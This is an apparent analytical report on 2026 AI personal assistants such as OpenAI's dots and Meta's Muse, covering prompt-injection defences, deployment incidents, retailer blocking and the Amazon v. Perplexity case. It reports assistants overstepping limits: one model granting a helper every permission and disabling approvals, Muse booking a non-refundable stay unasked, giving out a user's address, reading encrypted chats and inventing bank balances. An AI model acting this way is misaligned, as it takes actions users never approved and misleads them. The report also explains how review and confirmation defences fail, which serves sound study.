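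The episode matters for forecasts because the persistence that made the model more useful may also have made it less trustworthy. An assistant that keeps trying when a booking page fails will complete more errands, but will also have more chances to do something the user would have forbidden. By most benchmarks, GPT-6.1 Astra would have counted as progress towards unattended errands.

It also weakens the case for extrapolating from the improvement between Sol and Astra. GPT-6.1 then regressed, and GPT-6.2 roughly matched GPT-6 on most tests. Mowshowitz is even more pessimistic about the latest scores, arguing that tests become more misleading and the challenge grows as models improve, so a model that only matches earlier results has fallen behind. That may be too pessimistic about errands, since moving an appointment doesn't get harder each year. But three models in under three months, one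 of them unfit for release, don't show steady progress.

### What the defences cost

Training a model to recognise planted instructions restricts its autonomy less than other defences do, because the model can ignore the instruction and carry on booking a clinic appointment, for example. But training only makes the model less likely to obey planted instructions, and a model that becomes too suspicious will also ignore the clinic's genuine request for a form.

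Each dot works on its own cloud computer, so a malicious download doesn't land among the files on the user's laptop. This isolation doesn't protect connected accounts, because a dot with access to the user's email can send a damaging message from any computer. Isolation also means that the user has to connect or upload whatever the assistant needs to know, such as a school run recorded only in a file on the laptop.

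Permissions can be narrower still. An assistant might be allowed to read the calendar but not change it, or to pay up to £50. Such limits work well if software outside the model enforces them and the model can't alter them. In one of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to monitor and fix code. Astra gave the helper every available permission across its chat, code and task-management connections and turned off approval for individual actions. The drawback of a firm limit is that the assistant gets stuck whenever an errand takes an unexpected turn, for example if the clinic has moved its bookings to a different company's website.

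In automated review, a second model checks an agent's actions before they take effect. Judging by OpenAI's figures, it seems to help weaker agents most. Review cut Sol's rate of bad outcomes by four-fifths, from 22.0% to 4.3%, but Astra's by only a quarter, from 2.4% to 1.8%. If the reviewer had caught the same share of Astra's failures as of Sol's, Astra's rate would have dropped to about 0.5%. Astra has probably stopped making the obvious mistakes, and the ones it still makes are hard for the reviewer to catch too. In tests on dots, the reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised something. Developers therefore can't multiply the failure rates of two defences to get their combined rate.

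OpenAI warns that its extra automatic safety checks for Astra can slow, pause or end harmless tasks. In ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. If someone asks for a dentist appointment to be moved and then boards a plane, the request might still be waiting for their review when they land.

Confirmation reduces autonomy the most because it requires a person each time. It was worthwhile for Sol, where the policy cut unauthorised transactions by four-fifths, but it did much less for Astra. Its value also depends on the question being accurate and on the user reading it carefully enough, which most of Anthropic's paid testers failed to do. If an attacker has changed the account number on an invoice, "Pay the dentist £60?" will look normal. The assistant should show the payee's details and point out that they have changed, which it can do only if it has detected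 the change.

### A permanent weakness that attackers can exploit less often

These results don't refute Willison's argument that the danger lies in the design. No test has shown that a model can always separate the user's instructions from a stranger's, and people got past dots when automated attacks failed. Better training makes wrong judgements rarer, but it doesn't create the hard boundary that a surname box has.

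How often attacks succeed may matter more to one person than the design flaw, which doesn't determine that rate. Suppose ten million users each face one serious attack a year. About 377,000 of them would suffer a successful attack at a failure rate of 3.77%, 21,000 at 0.21%, and about 60,000 at the 0.6% implied by Gray Swan's test. The risk to any one user would be small enough that many people might reasonably accept it for a calendar or a shopping account. But tens of thousands of victims a year would be a serious problem for the company, and criminals could make a living from them. Attacks are also likely to increase as more people connect their bank accounts.

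So the measured improvements justify giving assistants more access than was sensible with Sol, but not unlimited access. The safest arrangement combines a model that resists nearly all attacks with fixed limits on the damage a successful one can do. If software let the assistant contact only the clinic and the partner and blocked payments, a successful injection might still book the wrong day or tell the partner something embarrassing, but it couldn't send the calendar to a stranger. Those limits would hardly inconvenience the user, because the errand involves only people the user already deals with.

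A first payment to a plumber is much harder to protect. The payee is new, the amount is unpredictable and the account details arrive by email, and all three would also be true of a forged invoice.

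## What deployed assistants have done

OpenAI tested dots on invented inboxes, where paying the wrong plumber lost no real money. Since September 2026, people have been connecting their own email, card statements and shopping accounts to dots and to Meta's Muse. The record is patchy and comes mostly from journalists, but it includes mistakes involving real money, addresses and private messages.

### From Operator to always-on assistants

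Operator, the browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, used a browser on OpenAI's servers, so users had to log in to each site there before it could do much. In July, OpenAI combined Operator's features with those of other agents in ChatGPT agent, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent to handle tasks as AI apps evolve* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested requests such as "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four". Few people made such requests regularly, and OpenAI now labels the announcement outdated.

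AI browsers such as Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and Google's Gemini in Chrome instead put the agent inside the browser where a person shops and reads email. The person is usually already logged in to their accounts, which saves a step but also gives the agent, and anyone who hijacks it, access to all of them.

OpenClaw, an open-source program that spread quickly in early 2026, went further. It runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps and can start work on a schedule. It mainly suited people who were comfortable installing it and deciding what it could access. Google's Gemini Spark and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work also came before Muse. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* described ChatGPT Work as able to work on a project for hours, though it typically produced slides and spreadsheets rather than bookings.

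Muse followed on 8 September and dots on 29 September. Faisal (2026) noted in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* that Anthropic released a research preview of a similar assistant, Claude Duet, on 21 October. Operator waited for a request, but these newer assistants also look for things to do, so what they may do unasked matters as much as how well they follow instructions.

### What Muse and dots may do unasked

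Muse gives each user a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, in Meta's cloud. Users choose which apps to connect and can disconnect them later. They can also opt out of having Meta train models on their conversations, and Meta says it keeps Muse data out of its advertising systems. To buy something, Muse fills the basket, shows the total and, once the user approves, pays through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe. Sataua (2026) reported these terms in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* at launch, when Muse was free for adults in the United States. Meta sells subscriptions to heavier users.

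A dot also has its own cloud computer, which is all it can access at first. Voorhees (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Dots* that it asked for access to other tools when new tasks required them. With permission, it can also work on the owner's Mac, as long as the ChatGPT app is open there.

When a dot has no task, it searches the connected apps for ways to help. Riley reports that its access is then read-only, so it can't send a message or change a booking. Once it has a task, any action that could affect an account or share information must first pass an automated review. With the user's permission, it can fill in logins saved in 1Password or ChatGPT's own password manager, and in the United States it can check out through Wallet. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that the user still approves every purchase.

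So neither product, as its maker describes it, would complete a purchase unattended even if the models never made a mistake.

The assistants differ more in availability than in features. Muse had reached Canada by late September but, according to Faisal, was still unavailable to European consumers in early December. OpenAI first offered dots on ChatGPT's Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, and on a business plan. On 2 December it extended them to the $20 Plus plan worldwide, including Europe, where regulatory approval had delayed them. Users must be adults, and the Free and Go plans don't include dots (Thesis9, *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?*, 2026).

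### Nine household tasks

About a week after Muse launched, a writer gave it access to email, credit cards and health data and asked it to help with ordinary family tasks. This is the most informative test of Muse, and its results are among the least flattering. *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (The News International, 2026) summarised them.

| Task | Result | What happened |
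|---|---|---|
| Sort a cluttered inbox | Succeeded | Produced a daily digest of important emails |
| Look for waste in card statements | Succeeded | Found an unused subscription |
| Review resting heart rate | Succeeded | Gave reasonable but unremarkable advice to sleep better |
| Organise a party at a trampoline park | Failed | The task relied too much on human judgement |
| Complete a school sign-up form | Failed | A Google login blocked it |
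| Follow a Girl Scouts planning discussion | Failed | The discussion was on WhatsApp, which Muse couldn't see |
| Renew a Girl Scouts membership | Failed | The payment page timed out |
| Book an annual physical | Failed | Muse couldn't get past an insurance check |
| Order cookies regularly, timed to a menstrual cycle | Failed | Period-tracking apps don't sync with Muse |

All three successes involved reading information and reporting on it. Every task that required Muse to book, buy or submit something failed.

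Three of the failures happened on websites, at a login, a payment page and an insurance form. Two happened because the relevant facts were in apps that Muse couldn't read, one of them owned by Meta. Only the party task seems to have failed mainly because Muse couldn't work out what to do. A more capable model might have tried the payment page again, but it still couldn't have read the WhatsApp group.

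Booking the physical is the closest of these tasks to the dentist errand. Muse asked for a date of birth and the last four digits of a Social Security number, then got stuck. The writer had given up sensitive details and still had to make the appointment. Muse did better with the cookies, where it noticed before the order was cancelled that it had added unwanted fees for same-day delivery.

The failed attempt in September is relevant to Cotra's forecast that AI would probably be able to organise a child's birthday party by the end of 2026, but doesn't refute it. The writer tried a new product, apparently once, and Cotra's forecast was about what the best AI could do. Still, the product failed to organise this party, although Cotra thought all the necessary components were available.

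### What reviewers liked

Other reviewers were much happier. Radochia, who had been slow to see the point of AI, concluded in *I tried Meta Muse for a week* (2026) that Muse was "actually pretty good?" Radochia thought that its friendly start, with no blank page to fill, would suit people new to AI. Radochia later compared it with dots in *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots* (2026) and stayed with Muse "for now".

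Radochia also found the new agents easier to use than earlier AI tools. The reviewer in Tom's Guide's *I used Meta Muse to automate 10 tasks* could hardly believe how well Muse handled tasks ranging from reminders to trip alerts.

Voorhees used a dot more and more in the days after the launch and found its requests for permission natural rather than annoying. But Voorhees complained that a dot could connect to only one Mac at a time, and that each Mac had to grant permission from its own screen, which is awkward when the owner is away. Each user could also have only one dot, and its single long conversation had no search. These are real nuisances, though Voorhees runs scripts on two spare Mac minis and so ran into them sooner than most people would.

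The warmest praise was for things assistants did without being asked. Ortiz (2026) had been "one of the biggest skeptics" of such agents but describes in *Dots opens up* being amazed by the observations a dot began sending soon after set-up. TechRadar's reviewer, in *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today*, was also impressed when a dot spotted something the reviewer had missed.

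This fits the results of the household test, since noticing things requires only reading. Alerts can also be helpful overall even if most of them aren't valuable. If a dot sends 20 in a month and three are valuable, its owner may be delighted and forget the other 17, whereas an assistant that moved only three of 20 dental appointments correctly would be useless. The reviews are therefore good evidence that people find these products helpful, but they provide little evidence about whether the products can finish an errand unsupervised.

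### Bank balances from nowhere

The most serious reports about Muse come from Meta's own staff. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation, drew on more than two dozen internal posts about things Muse had done without being asked. Employees described messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't sought and orders they hadn't placed. While one employee was using Muse to get weather and tide information for fishing, it added balances for accounts at Capital One and Charles Schwab, though the employee had never discussed banking with it.

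Muse may have shown employees other people's data, which would be a grave breach of privacy, or it may have made the messages up. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a member of Meta's Superintelligence team favoured the second explanation. This person told colleagues that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that it seemed to hallucinate messages in response. The messages tended to be about "the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security.

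Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents". He said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations and that Meta had already dealt with them. That does not explain the rest. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. Meta could presumably check its own records, but it has not published any such check.

If the assistant made up the balance, that is less alarming than if it leaked someone's real one. It's still bad for the person who receives the message, because they can't tell a made-up balance from a real one. An assistant that invents a dental appointment could send its user across town for nothing.

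One employee said that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If the reservation existed, Muse took an action that Meta says requires approval, so hallucination alone can't explain the incident. Only the employee's account is public, though, and the employee may have forgotten or misunderstood an earlier approval.

The report about Signal, the encrypted messaging service, has much better support. An employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister's Signal message, because she didn't recall giving it access. A colleague found that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones. Reuters then reproduced the access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group. Muse read Signal messages through notifications on an Android phone, and through accessibility and screenshot tools on a Mac. An iPhone blocked the same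 requests.

In those tests, people told Muse to read the messages, so the tests confirmed the route but not the unprompted reminder. Roberts said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Both sides may be describing the same event, because a user who taps "allow" for notifications during set-up has granted a permission but may well not realise that it covers the text of encrypted chats. Apple changed its operating system in the week of the report to give people more control over agents' access to data, after a magazine columnist accused Muse of reading private chats on a Mac.

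Meta later also said in its defence that employees use different versions of Muse from the public and often see features and behaviour that nobody else does (Сизов, 2026, *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані*, in Ukrainian). Some of the faults may therefore never have reached the public. Still, the public would have more trouble reporting them, because ordinary users have no internal group where they could learn that someone else got the same strange message.

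Two dozen posts can't show how common such faults are. If a million people used Muse in a day, a fault that affected one user in 100,000 would produce ten incidents. Almost every reviewer would miss it, but it would still be a serious problem for Meta.

### A buyer at the door

In late September, a user named Matt Robb let Muse handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. According to Robb's account and screenshots, Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup. Robb learned about this only after the buyer had come to the building and waited (Sood, 2026, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*).

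David Singleton of Meta replied that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He said that in similar past reports, Meta had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Even if that is right, this case may be different. Sood left both possibilities open, since Robb might have approved the steps without understanding what they meant.

By a benchmark's standards, the errand was going well, since Muse had found a buyer and arranged a sale, which is presumably what Robb wanted from the listing. But Robb didn't know that a stranger was coming to his home. Meta might record a confirmation that said "Offer pickup?" as permission, and the seller could still be surprised when the buyer arrived.

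The read-only rule for dots would not have prevented this, because it applies only when a dot has no task, and Robb had given Muse a task. Afterwards, Robb sensibly told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking first.

### The people making the calls

Some errands can't be done on a website. Many clinics and hairdressers take bookings by phone, so in September Meta began testing a feature that lets Muse call businesses to book a haircut, check stock or get a quote. The user then gets a transcript of the call.

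Contractors made some of those calls. In *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*, Stanciuc (2026) relayed internal posts that described handing requests to "a trained agent, who places the call and works it through". Meta had turned the option on for half of its employees, who could opt out. The posts concern a trial among staff and don't show that contractors handled calls for the public.

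One reason for involving people was that businesses didn't want to talk to software. An employee reported that an insurance company repeatedly hung up when Muse disclosed that it wasn't human (Pearl, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors*). A Meta vice-president said that human involvement could raise the success rate of calls into the high 90s per cent, compared with an unspecified "lower percentage of AI calling".

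Employees also worried that contractors would hear sensitive information, and one who read a transcript complained that the caller had made a racist reference. The vice-president apologised, calling the way the test was run "a miss", and said that the contractor no longer worked with Meta and that the company had rolled the feature back. Meta's public statement, however, described the employees' response as "overwhelmingly positive" and said that the company would release calling only when it was ready and "with the proper disclosures". It is unclear whether the rollback also covered calls made by AI.

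In 2015 Meta, then called Facebook, began testing a similar assistant called M in its Messenger app, with human trainers behind it. M never got beyond about 30% automation, and the company closed it in 2018. Users could have had a good experience even though people did most of the work. This makes it hard to judge an assistant's software by its results, because a completed haircut booking looks the same whether software or a contractor made the call.

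### Ten million downloads

Consumers have taken up Muse quickly. The app had 2.5 million downloads about two weeks after its release, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower cited by Stanciuc, and more than 10 million by mid-November. Švec (2026), in *Meta Muse, nový AI agent je hitem*, reported from the Czech Republic that after 12 days Muse was attracting more interest than ChatGPT had over the same period.

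ChatGPT began as a research preview from a little-known company, whereas Meta promoted Muse heavily to the more than 3.6 billion users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Ten million is less than 0.3% of those users, although most of them live in countries where Muse isn't available. The comparison shows that Meta can get people to try a free app, which was already fairly clear.

Retention is better evidence. By Meta's count, about a quarter of account holders return each day, a rate Paul calls strong. A quarter of the downloads wouldn't give the number of daily users, because some people download an app and never register, or install it on two devices. Meta's figure also doesn't show who comes back. The same quarter of users might return every day while the others have left, or everyone might return about every fourth day.

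It also doesn't show why users return. Muse sends people messages between sessions, so a user may open it to read an alert, hand over an errand, or question a message about someone's bank account. Each of these presumably counts as a return.

There are no comparable public figures for dots. Early figures would have been hard to interpret because, until December, the number of users depended more on OpenAI's servers and prices than on demand. Altman told Ortiz that OpenAI had limited the launch to Pro subscribers because dots need a lot of computing power and the company wanted to learn how people used them.

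### Who would let it pay

Surveys suggest that people prefer getting help with shopping to handing it over. Sataua cites one by the trade publication Vogue Business in which only 31% of respondents would outsource shopping to an AI agent, even one that understood their taste and purchase history. When asked about sharing data with AI, 72% would withhold their card details, 46% their browsing history and 40% their location. Only 2% said that AI consistently understood their personal style.

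The survey asked about fashion and beauty, which many people enjoy shopping for. The same respondents might gladly let software reorder dishwasher tablets. More than half had never used AI to shop for fashion or beauty, so they were judging something they hadn't tried. People also said they would never type a card number into a website, then did so once shops made it easy. Similarly, Muse's use of Link may matter more because it spares users from handing their card to an AI than because it is a safeguard.

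Behaviour so far suggests that people use assistants cautiously. During the 2025 holiday season, visits to retail websites from AI assistants and chatbots rose by 693.4%, according to Reuters figures that Sataua quotes. The percentage doesn't show how many visits there were, and most of these visitors presumably followed a link and then made any purchase themselves. The increase is evidence that shoppers ask AI what to buy, but not that they let it buy for them.

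The incidents and the download figures are both consistent with this. Someone can install Muse, enjoy its digest of emails every morning and never let it buy anything. That person counts towards the 10 million and uses Muse daily, but hasn't delegated any task that could go badly wrong.

### What the companies do not publish

Neither Meta nor OpenAI appears to have published the share of requested errands that Muse or dots complete correctly, which is the first figure an outsider would want in judging how dependable they are. The number of completed errands alone wouldn't help much, since a million completed bookings could accompany either ten thousand failures or three million.

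Users of dots can now watch, stop or redirect tasks from an activity screen, but there are no public figures on how often they do so, so it is unclear how much of the work people did themselves. There are also no public figures on how many approval questions an assistant asks per errand or how often users say no. The best evidence on whether people read the question before answering is still Anthropic's study of paid testers, which concerned programming.

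Failures that users discover later are harder to count. If an assistant books a clinic appointment for the wrong day, the user may find out weeks later and complain to the clinic rather than to the assistant's developer. Refunds, cancelled bookings and manual corrections would give a rough estimate, though some happen only because the user's plans changed. Companies have commercial reasons to keep these numbers private, because a firm that published an accurate failure rate would look worse than a rival that published none.

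Companies do measure at least some of their assistants' success rates. The vice-president who apologised for the contractor could compare the success rate of calls with and without human help, so Meta had measured both. The public knows only that the rate with human help was in the high 90s, and that the calls needed a person on the phone to reach it.

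## Whether websites and laws will admit assistants

A business can block an assistant from its website, just as the insurance company hung up on Muse. Better models help only a little, because the business has usually decided to keep the software out.

### One purchase and who can stop it

Suppose a user asks an assistant to buy an electric toothbrush from their usual shop. The shop, the bank and the assistant's maker can each stop the purchase.

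| Step | Who can stop it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Open the shop's website | Shop | Blocks traffic that looks automated, or shows a CAPTCHA |
| Sign in | Shop | Distrusts an unfamiliar computer and texts a code to the user's phone |
| Fill the basket | Assistant's maker | Leaves that shop or type of product out of its service |
| Place the order | Assistant's maker | Makes the software wait for the user's approval |
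| Pay | Bank or card company | Declines an unusual payment, or asks the cardholder to confirm it in an app |
| Receive the toothbrush | Shop | Cancels the order or closes the account for breaking its terms |

A more capable assistant can get past some of these barriers. It might solve the CAPTCHA, or read the code if it has access to the user's texts. But this may break the shop's terms of service, the contract a customer accepts when opening an account. The shop can also recognise automation from things the model doesn't control, such as an internet address that belongs to a data centre.

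The weakest barrier is robots.txt, a file of voluntary rules about where bots may go on a website. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that in August 2025 Amazon used it to exclude bots run by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. An agent in the user's own browser is also hard to tell from the user. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that such an agent uses the same links, buttons and forms as a person, so the site doesn't have to provide anything special for it.

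Financial companies are restricting access too. In late November, American Express told customers that an agent signing in with their credentials "may no longer be able to connect", according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). This could stop an assistant from making payments and from reading card statements, which was one of the few household tasks that Muse managed.

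Businesses get more traffic from AI agents than they did a year ago. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, a security company, recorded a hundredfold surge. However, Cheq sells a service that verifies shopping agents, and the traffic may still be small if it started from a very low base.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known legal dispute, over Perplexity's AI browser Comet, is about whether an assistant acting for a customer counts as the customer or as an intruder. Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks it to find something on Amazon, Comet's assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. The browser then contacts Amazon from the user's machine.

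*Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to label Comet's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October 2025 and sued a few days later under two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law.

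Amazon argued in its complaint that Perplexity was trespassing, and that using "code rather than a lockpick" made this no less unlawful (quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). In a public statement, Amazon compared Comet to food delivery apps, which operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon's letter (2025) raised the more practical objections that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment methods, and that Comet didn't let customers add a product to an existing delivery.

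Perplexity replied that the customer is logged in, that login details stay on the customer's device, and that Amazon "should love" easier shopping (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). It accused Amazon of caring more about showing people ads, which Amazon disputes. In a post quoted by Customer Experience Dive, it also said that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor".

Neither comparison fits very well. A delivery app advertises a restaurant's food to the public, whereas Comet acts only when an individual customer tells it to. And a shop doesn't have to let someone in just because a customer employs them, so Perplexity's argument doesn't show that Amazon must serve its software.

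On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the anti-hacking laws by continuing after Amazon told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on an earlier case that Facebook had won against a company called Power Ventures. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order during the appeal.

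According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the June hearing that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He said that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. On 4 August the court chose a different analogy and cancelled the injunction. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that "whoever" means a person and that Comet's assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user is the one who accesses Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users of AI browsers criminals.

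Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court left the decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). This is the latest ruling, and the case continues.

The ruling is also narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), and added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back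 to court*). This could matter a great deal if the disputed statement concerns how Comet connects to Amazon, because the August decision depended on that.

Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. According to Ropes & Gray, hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn, won in the Ninth Circuit in 2022 under the anti-hacking law. A lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. But hiQ had also used fake profiles, whereas a Comet user shops through a real account.

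The ruling may put users at greater risk. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in a comment on McCarthy's post whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves. Amazon seems unlikely to sue a customer over a small purchase, since closing the customer's account would be much easier.

### Assistants that run in the cloud

The August decision doesn't require Amazon to admit any assistant. Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from it. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice about "an unauthorized AI agent". Amazon said that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that passwords go into secure storage, which Muse can use without reading them. Both statements could be true, because a company can store a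 password without giving its model access to it.

Meta is probably in a weaker legal position than Perplexity. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse runs in Meta's cloud, which means a computer run by Meta contacts the shop. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might treat this design differently. The same would apply to dots, which also work from a cloud computer by default, though a dot that works on its owner's Mac is more like Comet. Keeping an assistant off the user's laptop protects the files there, but it may also remove the defense that worked for Perplexity.

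Amazon has a commercial reason to refuse as well. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, and sponsored results are of little use to software sent to buy one toothbrush. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. But Amazon has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested a feature that buys from other companies' websites. In October 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was "having conversations" with makers of outside agents.

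Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, welcomed Muse while Amazon banned it (Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*). In October, Walmart began letting agents shop for customers, with purchase approvals and privacy safeguards (Sunil (2026), in *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers*). Walmart admits only approved agents, under limits the customer sets, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). It still has barriers against unauthorised bots, so even a capable assistant is shut out without Walmart's approval.

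### Agreed connections

If a business offers a connector, an assistant can use it instead of navigating the website in a browser as a person would. Several standards for such connections already exist, and they serve different purposes.

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024, is the most general. A business runs a small server that lists the actions an assistant may take, such as "find slots" or "move appointment", and the information each one needs. The assistant picks an action, fills in the details and gets a result. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all adopted the protocol in 2025, so one connection can serve several companies' assistants. The clinic still has to provide the connection and decide what it allows.

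The *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, from OpenAI and Stripe, covers checkout. The assistant sends the shop a basket, and the shop returns the total with tax and delivery. Once the user agrees, the assistant passes on a payment token, which stands in for the user's card and works only at that shop, up to a set amount. The shop takes the payment and remains the seller. OpenAI launched the protocol in September 2025, starting with American sellers on Etsy.

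Google's *Agent Payments Protocol*, from the same month, covers how to prove that a user authorised a purchase. The user signs a digital record, called a mandate, that either approves a particular basket or sets conditions in advance, such as "this toothbrush, if it drops below £50". A mandate with conditions would let an assistant buy something while the user is asleep, and would leave evidence of what the user had agreed to. More than 60 companies, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express, backed the protocol at its announcement, though backing a standard is much easier than building it into every checkout.

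*Signed agent identity* addresses Amazon's complaint that agents don't identify themselves. The assistant's maker attaches a cryptographic signature to each request, and the website checks it against a public key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests this way in 2025. A valid signature shows which company's software sent the request, but not that the user wants the purchase. It also makes the agent easier to block, so a maker has little reason to sign requests to a shop that refuses all agents.

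Retailers seem to be moving toward admitting assistants. EconoTimes' *AI Shopping Tools Move Toward Checkout as Retailers Guard Data and Ads* (2026) reports that by November 2026, Google had announced a commerce protocol and Walmart was planning "Agent Profiles". Shops have an incentive to admit assistants because each completed connection can bring them sales.

Shopping is only part of what people ask assistants to do. Muse failed six household tasks, and a checkout standard would probably have fixed only the Girl Scouts membership, because none of the others failed at a payment page. Dots can reach thousands of apps, but these may not include a user's own dentist, school or council. Coverage of ordinary errands will therefore probably be patchy for years, and much better for large retailers and travel companies than for small clinics.

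### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

If the assistant orders the wrong toothbrush, the user can usually return it. In the EU and Britain, shoppers have 14 days to cancel most online purchases without giving a reason. That right doesn't cover a hotel room or concert ticket for a particular date, which are the kinds of things people want an assistant to book.

Card-fraud rules give users limited protection against an assistant's mistakes. In the United States, a credit-card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised charges, but a charge is unauthorised only if the buyer had no authority from the cardholder. Someone who tells an assistant to buy a toothbrush has given it authority, so the charge is probably authorised even if the assistant buys the wrong model. A purchase the user never requested, like the Airbnb stay that a Meta employee reported, is more likely to be refunded, but the card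 company may still argue that the user gave the software the means to pay.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning could make this worse for users if other courts extended it. If the assistant is only a tool, its purchase looks like the user's own. This is speculation, since the judges limited their decision to the anti-hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. The card companies could settle much of the issue through their own rules, as the State of AI Report expects Visa or Mastercard to do.

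### Why Europe often waits

European users got dots about nine weeks after their first release, and are still waiting for Muse.

Several EU laws affect AI assistants. Privacy rules set strict conditions for handling health data, and almost any inbox contains some, along with the personal details of everyone who has written to the user. The Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest platforms, restricts how companies such as Meta combine personal data from different services without consent. Payment rules often require customers to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint, which an assistant can't do alone.

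Two earlier delays, both under a year, give an idea of how long this takes. Meta paused the European launch of its Meta AI chatbot in June 2024, after the Irish privacy regulator objected to its training plans, and released a limited version in March 2025. Apple held back Apple Intelligence from European iPhones in 2024, citing the Digital Markets Act, and released it there in April 2025. Companies that dislike a law do, however, have an interest in blaming it for delays.

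The same product can also do less in some countries. In the United States a dot can pay through Wallet, while Meta's description of Muse in Singapore covers researching products and comparing prices, according to EconoTimes.

### How access changes the forecasts

If businesses agree to let assistants connect directly to their systems, some errands could become dependable well before agents are good at using websites. Forecasts extrapolated from browser benchmarks would miss this. With a connection to the clinic, moving the dentist appointment might take four requests instead of 40 actions. At 98% accuracy per step, the chance of finishing without an error would rise from 45% to 92% with no improvement in the model.

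Refusals by businesses can prevent more errands from being completed than an assistant's mistakes do. Suppose an assistant completes 95% of errands at businesses that admit it, but a third of businesses don't. It then completes about 63% of all errands. Improving the model until it completes 99% of errands at businesses that admit it would raise the overall rate to only 66%, whereas persuading half of the refusing businesses to admit it would raise the rate to 79%.

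An assistant's access to websites can also change much faster than its skill. Muse could shop at Amazon on 19 September but not on 21 September, although it was just as capable.

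## What evidence would confirm or undermine a forecast

A forecast that assistants will reliably handle personal web tasks by 2028 would be hard to confirm or undermine because it doesn't define "reliably". An optimist could cite a user whose assistant booked everything correctly all year, a sceptic could cite one whose assistant booked the wrong day, and both could claim to have been right. The deadline is also unclear, since "by 2028" could mean the first day of that year or the last.

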